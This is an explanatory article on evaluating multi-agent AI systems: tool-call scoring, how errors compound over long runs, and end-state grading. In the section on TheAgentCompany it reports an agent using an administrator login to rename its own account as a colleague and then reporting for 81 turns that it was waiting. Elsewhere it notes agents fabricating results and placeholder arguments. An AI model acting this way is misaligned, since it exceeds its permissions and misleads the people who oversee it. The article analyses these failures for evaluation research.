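# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems beyond valid tool calls: how errors compose over a run

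## What a valid tool call does and does not show

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model receives a task, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to a program, each with a function name and arguments, such as `get_order(order_id=1182)`. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, executes the calls, returns the results and controls when the run ends.

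In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work on one task, communicating through plain-language messages or shared files. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures of six systems, including Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and four other agents: a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and a terminal agent. A run is one attempt at a task, and its trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

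A run can fail even when every call in its trace is valid and every message seems sensible.

### How a per-call check works

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of this kind. BFCL tests one model at a time, never a team. Each basic item contains a user's question, a description of the available functions (the schema), and the call or calls that count as correct.

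Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the UK AI Security Institute's port of the test, gives one item in full. The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The schema offers one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which requires two integers, `n` and `k`, and a decimal number, `p`. The accepted call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

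A syntax-tree check of a model's answer goes like this:

1. The scorer parses the answer into a syntax tree, a structure with the function name at the top and the arguments below it. Spacing no longer matters after this step. Text that does not parse fails.
2. It compares the function name with the accepted one.
3. It looks for the required arguments and checks their types. `n="20"` fails here, because the value is text and the schema specifies an integer.
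4. It compares the values with the accepted values. `p=60.0` fails here.

The last two steps check different things. A call with `p=60.0` is syntactically correct because the function exists and the argument has the right type. The leaderboard catches the wrong value only because someone wrote down the right answer beforehand. A harness in a live system has the schema but no answer key, so the call goes through unless the function checks the range itself.

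Recent models still lose points on this test. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each alone, on 309 single-turn items from the current version. The scorer lowercased the argument values and stripped punctuation, then counted an item as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments. With ordinary JSON calls, scores ran from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 81.9% and the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2%, a gap that is hard to read as a ranking of the two as agents.

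The functions in that experiment were stubs. In the variant where models wrote their calls as Python code, for instance, each stub recorded its arguments and returned them without contacting any service. A pass therefore means that the arguments matched. No call changed an order or moved money, and the model never had to handle the consequences of an earlier call.

### What the leaderboard added later

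The leaderboard now tests much more than single calls. According to the release notes of Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind it, the second version came out in August 2024 and used functions and questions from real users. The third, in September 2024, added multi-turn conversations. The fourth, in July 2025, added web search, memory, and a test of how sensitive a model is to format changes.

The multi-turn part uses a different scoring method. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that the scorer checks both the model's response and the state of a simulated system, such as a virtual file system, after each turn. Both must match the reference at every turn, or the whole item fails. Some items withhold a function or parameter that the task needs. A separate hallucination test gives credit when the model makes no call, so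 a model that outputs nothing does well on it.

These additions now make up most of the score. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation lists the weights as 40% for the agentic tasks, 30% for multi-turn, and 10% each for the expert-written single-turn items, the user-contributed ones and the hallucination test. A model that got everything right in the last three categories and nothing right in the others would score 30 out of 100.

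The leaderboard last changed on 12 April 2026, according to the third-party tracker LLM Reference, so it lacks models released since then. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 ranked fourth, with 72.38% overall and 68% on the multi-turn tasks. Patil and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory, dynamic decisions and long-horizon reasoning remained open problems.

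State checks can also produce wrong verdicts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts read 200 BFCL traces from a single model, MiniMax-M2.7, and disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. Of 50 multi-turn tasks inspected more closely, the scorer had marked 25 as failed, 20 of them for state mismatches. Some of these mismatches were real omissions, while others came from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the task. The 20% disagreement rate should not be applied to single-turn items without more evidence, since the errors the paper describes come from comparing states.

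### Four questions about a call

"Was the call correct?" can mean at least four things, and an evaluator needs different material to answer each.

The schema is enough to determine whether a call is well formed, but this is a weak condition. In several of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, an agent passed a placeholder to a tool, such as the literal text `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` instead of a key, and the tool then reported success. The placeholder was valid under the schema because the schema only requires a string.

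**Is it the right call given the present state?** The evaluator has to know the state to answer this. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests single agents on long chains of requests to web services. In one task, a nightly data pull has failed because an access token expired, and the agent has to refresh the token and fetch the live reading from the service's current address. An older address still works but returns different numbers, so a well-formed request to it would get a response with the wrong reading.

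**Is the call allowed at this point in the sequence?** Elkoussy and Perez (2026) argue in *AgentLTL* that a medical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications has made an error even if its recommendation is sound. Only a procedural rule, a condition on the order or presence of actions in the trace, can detect that error. A call can also be validly formatted without being permitted. Wang and colleagues treat valid format, permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, so a harness that enforces one of them does not thereby enforce the other two.

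Evaluators usually check whether a run reached the right result with end-state grading, which scores the database, files or accounts that the run leaves behind. But sometimes the user also needs an answer, which an agent can fail to deliver even after doing all the other work. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models under the same simple harness. On chains of 20 subtasks, excluding those that no model passed, 77% of the failing runs reached the correct final state and failed only at delivering the answer.

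Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a similar division, with separate scores for tool invocation, task completion and verification of the outcome. Their scheme does not score the order of actions separately, though order matters a good deal when several agents share a job and one is supposed to check another.

### A refund in which every call is valid

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. An online shop handles refunds with four agents. A customer wants 40 euros back for one item of order 1182.

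The intake agent reads the customer's message and tells the others to "refund order 1182". The lookup agent calls `get_order(order_id=1182)` and reports the order total, 480 euros. The payment agent calls `issue_refund(order_id=1182, amount=480)`. The reviewer compares the refund with the order total and approves it because they match, although the customer was owed only 40 euros.

Both tool calls pass a schema check, so the per-call score is two out of two. A stricter test that compares each call with accepted answers, as BFCL does, may still miss the error. If an evaluator tests the payment agent alone, giving it the same instruction to refund order 1182 and the same total of 480 that it had in the run, the natural answer key is a refund of 480, and the agent passes. The lookup agent also passes, because it found the total as instructed. The figure of 40 euros appears only in the customer's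 message, which only the intake agent read.

Scoring a single tool call against an answer key takes the call's input as given. This is harmless in a benchmark item, where the input is the user's own question. In a multi-agent system, much of the input comes from other agents, so a call can match the key even when it relies on their errors.

The weakness is in the intake agent's message, which a per-call check doesn't examine. The message is a short English sentence with no schema. It correctly says that the customer wants a refund on order 1182, but leaves out which item and how much.

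For the payment call, the four questions give these answers:

| Question | What the evaluator needs | Answer for the refund of 480 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call well formed? | The function's schema | Yes |
| Is it the right call given the present state? | The order and the customer's original request | No, the amount should be 40 |
| Is it allowed at this point in the sequence? | The shop's rules and the trace so far | It depends: a rule that the reviewer must approve before money moves would forbid it |
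| Did the run reach the right result? | The intended final balance | No, 440 euros too much left the account |

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers of dependable computer systems divide such a mishap into three stages, and Wang and colleagues apply the same terms to agents. A fault is the cause, and an error is the wrong state that results. A failure is the moment the system breaks its specification, which is the description of what it should deliver and what it must not do along the way.

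In the refund case, the fault is the intake agent's omission of the item and the amount. The error is the resulting task, which the other agents treat as a refund of the whole order. It appears first as a vague instruction, then as a payment of 480 euros, then as an approval. The failure occurs when 480 euros leave the account instead of the specified 40.

The distinction is useful because a fault can lead to an error without causing a failure. If the payment agent had reread the customer's message before it paid, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure. A malformed call often ends the same way. The harness rejects it, the agent reads the error message and sends a corrected call, and the customer never notices. If runs are scored by counting invalid calls, that run loses points and the refund run gets a perfect score.

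Who wrote the specification and what it contains also matter. If the shop's specification covered only the customer's satisfaction, the overpayment might count as a success. Wang and colleagues therefore specify the desired outcome, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget.

### The agent that renamed itself

A stranger failure occurred in a run from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm that Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built to test agents on office work. The firm has 175 tasks, internal websites and a chat service on which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the agent's coworkers. *TheAgentCompany* reports results for twelve models, tested mostly in OpenHands, a single-agent harness. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. These models are now old, but the way the run went wrong is still worth knowing,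 whatever today's models would score.

An agent was asked to find out from a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Xu and colleagues briefly mention the episode as a case of an agent that could not find the right person and made itself a fake shortcut. Wang and colleagues reconstruct it from the released log. The agent had an administrator's login to the chat service. It opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the repository being copied, and the account kept its new name.

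The chat service accepted the renaming and delivered the message, so both tool calls were valid. Both actions were still wrong in the circumstances, since the obvious step was to search the staff directory and the real Alex Turner never received the question. Nothing in the task gave the agent permission to edit user accounts, so the renaming also exceeded its authority. A single turn of waiting would have been reasonable, but not 81 turns.

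Counting actions does not help much here. The log contains 98 actions by the agent, which changed only two things outside the agent itself, the account name and the colleague's inbox. If the actions behind those two changes were marked wrong and the rest right, the score would be 96 out of 98. The agent's observations twice contained evidence of the mix-up, and it did not act on either.

Strictly, this was a single agent in an environment with simulated people, not a multi-agent system, but the run closely resembles the refund run. In both, a wrong belief about the task entered early, and each later step made sense given that belief. In the refund run, the belief was that the whole order needed refunding, and here it was that Alex had received the question.

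### What per-call checks are good for

Per-call checks are still worth running first in an evaluation. They take very little compute, because ordinary code can compare two syntax trees without a second model. They also give the same result every time for the same output. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for agents, rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because it avoids the cost and variance of an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output.

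Per-call records are exact enough to lead an engineer to a specific defect. Patel and colleagues also had their 14 models write calls as short Python scripts instead of JSON. Scores for three older OpenAI models fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. All three wrote the two characters `\n` where a real line break belonged, so any script longer than one line crashed. GPT-4.1's largest drop, from 98.1% to 40.4%, was on tasks that chain several calls. The per-call record led to this formatting bug, whereas an evaluator who saw only failed runs might have spent days investigating planning or memory.

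A valid call is necessary wherever the work depends on that call. If the payment system rejects the payment agent's call, the agent cannot refund the 40 euros, even if that is the right amount. Inspect Evals offers its port as a way to find a model's problems with tool calling before testing it on more complex tasks.

The available figures suggest that checking whether tool calls are valid could catch only a small share of failures in multi-agent systems, though the share is uncertain. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their origins. They attributed 7 to the interface with tools, 40 to wrong decisions that an agent made with adequate information, and 25 to fabrications, where an agent asserted a fact or a result it had never observed or filled an argument with a placeholder. Claude labeled the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how closely human readers would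 agree with it. They expect a human check to change some of the labels, but it would have to change a great many before malformed calls became the main problem.

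## How errors build up over a run

The refund went wrong within four steps. Many agent runs take dozens or hundreds of steps, and each one can introduce an error. Engineers often estimate the cumulative effect with a one-line formula. The formula is often wrong, but it is a good place to start because its errors have identifiable causes.

### The product rule

Suppose a task needs N steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the agent gets all of them right with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, that is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. Wang and colleagues, who use the formula only as a baseline, note that the probability falls below one half at 69 steps.

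Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s = 0.5, an agent that is right 90% of the time at each step can run for about 7 steps before its chance of finishing without an error falls to 50%. At 99% it can run for 69 steps, and at 99.9% for 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but by this formula it allows tasks ten times as long.

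The rule assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they fail independently, and that nobody repairs an error. An evaluator can easily account for unequal steps by multiplying their individual success probabilities. Four steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.98 have an 84.7% chance that all succeed, compared with 84.9% for four steps at their average of 0.96.

Independence matters much more. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 98% of the time on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, so the rule predicts a 37% success rate over 100 steps. The true rate is 57%, because all the errors fall in the same half of the runs.

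### Hazard, and the half-life argument

A more general formula does without these assumptions. The hazard at step t, written λ_t, is the probability that a run first fails at that step, given that it has not failed before. The probability of getting through N steps without failing is then

S_N = (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × ... × (1 − λ_N)

This holds for any run, because the hazards can take any values. The product rule is the special case in which the hazard is 1 − p at every step and the first error counts as a failure. An evaluator needs to find out how the hazard changes during a run.

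The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case for a constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used results from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR had given single agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by the time a human needed for it. If the hazard is constant, an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human minutes, and its success rate halves every time the task grows by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life.

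METR's best agent at the time, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on half of 59-minute tasks. If the hazard, or risk of failure per minute of task length, is constant, its success rate should be 25% at about two hours and 80% at 19 minutes. METR's estimate for 80% was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing one means failing the whole task, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

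The fit was worse for other models. With a constant hazard, the task length for 50% success is about 3.1 times the length for 80%, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a ratio of 4 to 6. Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower shape means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The fitted shapes were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

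The data do not establish that the hazard falls during a run, so a run that has survived its first hour may not be safer in its second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length reflects both how the hazard changes within a task and how much tasks differ from one another.

Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 45% of the time overall. A single constant hazard for all tasks would then predict 20% at two hours, but the actual average is 36%, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour and its success on the easy ones declines slowly. The overall curve suggests a falling hazard, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao simulated similar data, with a constant hazard inside every task, and the Weibull fit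 gave a shape of 0.53. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao proves that a success curve can even be compatible with a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart, but only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

Zhao tested that condition in four experiments with two open reasoning models, each working alone on a synthetic task with checkable steps. Each model received a shorter and a longer version of the same problem. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the steps shared by both versions was lower in the longer one. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop, though only about half on the second model. When the lists were held fixed, asking for more steps had little effect on the first model's accuracy but added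 to the drop on the second.

This makes the product rule less reliable, because an evaluator who measures p on short tasks and raises it to the power of 100 assumes that p stays the same in a 100-step task.

### A model with recovery

The other weak assumption is that nobody repairs an error. In the previous section's terms, the product rule treats every error as a failure. Wang and colleagues separate the two in a model where a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated run contains an error that has not yet caused a failure.

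At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. Wang and colleagues chose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 for illustration and did not measure them.

Every run starts clean. After one step, 97% are still clean and 3% are contaminated. If agents never recover (r = 0), the second step gives:

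- clean: 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09%
- contaminated: 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 5.76%
- failed: 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%

With r = 0.25, a quarter of the contaminated runs become clean again at that second step. The clean share becomes 94.84%, the contaminated share 5.01%, and the failed share is the same. The difference is still less than one percentage point, but it keeps growing. The table shows the shares after 100 steps. Wang and colleagues give rounded figures for r = 0 and r = 0.25, and the other two rows follow from the same equations.

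| Recovery rate r | Chance that a contamination ends in failure | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The second column explains the others. A contaminated run must eventually either recover or fail, and the chance that it fails before it recovers is b / (r + b). Without recovery, every error eventually causes the run to fail, while with r = 0.25 the run recovers from five errors in six.

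A small chance of recovering from errors can help as much as halving the rate at which they occur. Halving q from 0.03 to 0.015 while leaving r at zero raises survival to 0.31. Keeping q at 0.03 and raising r to 0.05, a one-in-twenty chance per step of correcting an existing error, has the same effect.

The model also gives a reason not to judge a run by whether it has failed yet. With no recovery, more than half of the runs still going at step 100 are contaminated. A run has to become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard of failure is zero at the first step and then climbs to a plateau, even though q, r and b never change. A rising failure rate early in a run therefore does not prove that the agent is getting worse at its work.

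Nobody seems to know realistic values of r for agent teams. The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate r, because the sample excludes runs that recovered and succeeded.

### Do errors make further errors more likely?

In the three-state model, q is constant and a contaminated run can at worst fail at a fixed rate. Several experiments suggest that an error can also lower the accuracy of later steps.

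The cleanest of these comes from Sinha and colleagues, who tested single language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

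Longer conversations are harder for models in general, so earlier mistakes might not have caused the decline. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

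Because the researchers controlled the history, this is good evidence of cause and effect. But the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may explain this. A model can do without its old totals in this task because all the words are still in the conversation. The payment agent in the refund run could not have done the same because it never received the customer's message.

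In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looks for a similar effect in more realistic work, using about 7,000 single-agent runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. Lee counts a call as off-path if its tool appears in half or fewer of the successful runs for that task. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, against a baseline of 18.1%.

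An off-path call is not necessarily a mistake. An agent that finds an unusual solution makes many of them, and an agent that opens an unusual tool often has good reason to call it several times in a row. The effect was nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7). The measure also doesn't detect errors of content. All four agents in the refund run used the expected tools, so the run would look normal by this measure.

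Still, when the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task, the successful runs kept somewhat closer to the usual tools than the failed ones. The difference was undetectable in the first half of the run and became clear only near the end. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and Lee did not carry out the restarts.

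*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the steepest decline. The study covers nine older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, each working alone on synthetic tasks. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and must inspect each node with a tool call to find the next. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on chains of two links, but the best success rate on chains of 16 was 33%.

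Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard, but a hazard is the chance of a first error among runs that have not yet gone wrong, and the average also includes runs that had. The same figures could arise if the chance of a first error stayed constant and agents performed poorly after making one. Mittal's report that agents rarely recovered from an error fits this explanation.

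The paper's forecasts need even more caution. Mittal projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100 from an average step reliability of 0.61. With that reliability, the product rule gives 2% over 8 steps and practically zero over 100. Averaging separate forecasts for many models and tasks, some with near-perfect reliability, could produce the slower decline in the paper, but the paper does not describe the calculation that way.

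These studies also reached conflicting results on whether shortening the history helps. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, presumably because fewer old errors remained in view. Mittal found that a shortened history made performance decline faster. Both tasks were artificial, and in the one Sinha and colleagues used, the latest total summarises everything before it. An agent that needs a detail from 40 turns ago would lose it if shown only recent turns.

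Wang and colleagues also note an older finding about SWE-agent, a single coding agent. With GPT-4, 90.5% of its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded, but the rate was only 57.2% after a failed edit. This could mean that a failed edit makes the agent worse at the edits that follow. It could equally mean that some files are harder to edit, so both first and later attempts on them fail more often.

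### Why clustered errors help the average run

Even when errors lead to more errors, long runs often do better than the product rule predicts, because of how evaluators usually estimate p.

An agent might err on 1% of steps until its first error, and on half of all steps after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%, however it behaves after a first error. Its average accuracy over all steps in all runs is about 81%. An evaluator who raised that average to the power of 100 would predict fewer than one error-free run in a billion.

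Later errors lower the average accuracy per step, but they occur in runs that had already failed. The p in the product rule must therefore be the accuracy of a step given that every earlier step was right. The effect that Sinha and colleagues found matters instead for the chance of recovery. An agent that gets worse after an error is less likely to notice and repair it, and the three-state model shows how much a run's success depends on such repairs.

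### Chains that beat the rule

Wan and colleagues' benchmark directly compares the product rule with the performance of real agents. The team works at Postman, which makes software for building and testing web services, and released every transcript. A program generated 13 simulated services, called worlds, each with a sequence of up to 20 subtasks. An agent can be given one subtask alone or a chain in which later subtasks may depend on earlier results. Each of the 19 models, working as a single agent, tried every task five times. A run passes only if the simulated service ends in the right state and the agent returns the right answer.

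Models passed 92.9% of single subtasks. To predict the success rate for chains of 20 subtasks, the researchers multiplied the single-subtask pass rates separately for each model and each world, which gave 41.4%. The models actually passed 74.4% of these chains. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were almost identical.

Both percentages cover nine worlds. Wan and colleagues left out two others. No model completed the full chain in either of them, and the grader checked some intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention. Including those two worlds lowers the observed pass rate to 60.9%.

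Part of the gap comes from the grading. In a chain, the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on, so an agent can skip some of the others or get them wrong without penalty. The median successful run needed only 14 tool calls for 20 subtasks. N in the formula was therefore less than 20. The prediction of 41.4% corresponds to about 95.7% per subtask. At that rate, an agent would have a 74.4% chance of getting about seven subtasks right in a row.

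Wan and colleagues also think that success is correlated within a run, because a model that does well early in a world tends to do well later. They do not separate this effect from the grading, so the 33-point gap does not measure how well agents recover.

Most failures also came at the end of the chain. In 169 of the 219 failing runs (77%), agents reached the right final state and then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer. Just two worlds account for 167 of those runs. The published counts imply that agents passed only 21 of 190 runs in those two worlds but 615 of 665 (92.5%) in the other seven, practically the same rate as for single subtasks.

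In seven of the nine worlds, a chain of 20 barely reduced the agents' success, but in the other two the agents nearly always failed. A per-step error rate describes this pattern poorly. Agents failed more often on longer chains, on average, because those chains were more likely to include one of the few things the agents could not do. An engineer trying to improve these results would do better to study how agents deliver the final answer in those two worlds than to make every tool call slightly more accurate.

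### A million steps without an error

If errors are random and independent, repetition can remove them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used repetition to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. An agent with 99% accuracy per move would have no realistic chance of finishing.

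The MAKER system treats every move as a separate job. A fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns one move. Ordinary software repeats the call, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of any other. It also throws out answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these are more often wrong. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

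Voting can greatly reduce errors here. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, independently, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of four lowers the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance of success to 99%.

Few tasks allow this. Someone must know in advance how to divide the work into small steps, and a short description of the current state must contain everything the next step needs. Software must be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle but hard for a paragraph of a report. The calls also must not have side effects until the vote is over.

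Above all, the errors have to differ from one call to the next for voting to help. Majority voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running-total task with Gemma3-12B. It would not have helped in the refund run, because ten copies of the payment agent, each told to refund order 1182 and given a total of 480 euros, would probably have voted for 480.

### When to use the product rule

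The product rule is a reasonable estimate when all N steps are necessary, nothing repairs an error, and p is the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were correct, measured on tasks about as long as the ones of interest. If tasks differ in difficulty, the evaluator should calculate the product for each task and then average the results, because averaging p first gives a figure that is too low.

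Under these conditions, designers can also use the rule to set a target for accuracy per step. A process with 50 steps that must all be right needs an accuracy of about 99.9% per step to succeed 95% of the time. If the agents are far below that, designers can either add checks to raise the recovery rate or reduce the number of steps that have to be right.

Teams of agents need extra care because the list of steps may leave out the handoffs between them. If the lookup agent, the payment agent and the reviewer each pass 99% of their own tests, multiplying those rates gives 97%, however often the intake agent forgets to mention the refund amount. If it forgets in one partial refund in ten, at most 90% of partial refunds can come out right, unless another agent goes back to the customer's message. Sinha, Lee, Mittal, Wan and their colleagues all tested models or agents working alone, so their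 results don't cover these handoffs.

The product rule is least reliable for predicting long runs from short tests, which is what people most want it for. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict the reliability of long runs. For now, an evaluator who wants to know how often a team of agents completes a 100-step job has to run the whole job many times. Comparing the result with the product rule's prediction is still useful. A success rate well above the prediction suggests that agents are recovering from errors, that some steps were unnecessary, or that errors cluster in a few runs. A rate well below it suggests that steps get harder in longer tasks or that errors enter at an untested point.

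## Defining success and grading the end state

A success rate for whole runs means little until success is defined. The evaluator should write the definition down before any agent starts, because it is easy to accept a plausible result afterwards, as the reviewer in the refund run did.

### Writing the specification

Wang and colleagues' list of outcome, lasting conditions, authority and budget works as a template. For the refund, it could read:

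- Goal: the customer receives 40 euros for the one item, and a message stating the amount refunded.
- Unchanged: everything else in order 1182, and all other orders and customer records.
- Permitted actions: every agent may read order 1182. Only the payment agent may issue a refund, and only once. Only the intake agent may write to the customer.
- Budget: 20 tool calls and five minutes for the whole team.

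The last two items need more detail for a team than for a single agent. Each permission has to name the agent that holds it, or the lookup agent could issue refunds without breaking a rule. The budget has to cover all the agents together. A limit of 20 calls each would give four agents 80 calls, and comparing them with a single agent that had 20 would be unfair.

Goals and permissions also need separate lists, because an agent can reach the goal and still do something it wasn't permitted to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the two in a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks for single agents. Each task has a starting state, conditions the final state must meet, and a list of permitted writes, meaning actions that change stored data or send something. If a user asks to move one meeting in a weekly series, the agent may not cancel the series. If the user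 asks it to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" and there are two such emails, the list of permitted writes is empty, because the agent should ask which one the user means.

People can disagree about where such a boundary lies. If an agent answers a customer's email and also comments on the internal ticket about the same problem, the benchmark counts the comment as unauthorized, but some users would welcome it. A written list at least lets others see the choice and recalculate the scores under a looser list.

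### Grading a run step by step

With the specification written, end-state grading has five steps:

1. The harness restores a fixed copy of the database, files and accounts, so that nothing remains from an earlier run.
2. The agents work until all of them have stopped or the budget runs out, and the harness then saves the final state. An orchestrator's announcement that the job is done is too early a moment to save it if another agent is still writing.
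3. The grader compares the final state with the expected one.
4. It looks for changes outside the task.
5. It checks what the agents told the user.

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which the software company Sierra released in June 2024, made the third step popular. Its 165 original tasks put an agent in customer service at an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy to follow, talks with a language model that plays the customer, and uses tools that read and change a database. For each task, an annotator lists the writes that a correct agent would make. The grader compares the database that the agent leaves behind with the one those writes should produce, so the agent may look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes.

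Grading the end state makes the grade depend almost entirely on writes. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far the number of actions in each run differed from the reference. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing write was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. They conclude that safeguards should concentrate on writes. The advice is sensible, but the grading method accounts for part of the gap, since a lookup cannot change the database.

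*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) describes the second version of the benchmark, which added phone support tasks where the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the repair. In its airline and retail tasks, a run passes only if the database is correct and the agent has given the customer all the required information (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

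### Current scores on τ-bench and its successors

The older τ-bench tasks no longer separate the strongest models very well. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into Japanese and also reran the English original, always with a single agent. The table shows some of their English results as average percentages over three attempts. The figures in brackets come from the benchmark's own scoring, and the others from a version the researchers corrected.

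| Model | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 (85.3) | 85.1 (82.7) | 81.3 (84.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 (89.3) | 98.2 (98.8) | 80.7 (84.2) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 (86.7) | 98.5 (99.7) | 88.9 (88.3) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7 (93.3) | 52.0 (98.7) | 50.9 (85.3) |

The last row shows a very small model apparently beating all the others on airline tasks. The original scoring treats an empty response or a malformed tool call as an infrastructure fault, so the harness retries up to three times and excludes the run from the average if the problem persists. Half of the small model's airline runs (75 of 150) ended in an empty response. Yano and colleagues count such runs as failures. Before testing, an evaluator should decide which runs may be excluded, and an agent's own malformed calls don't justify excluding a run.

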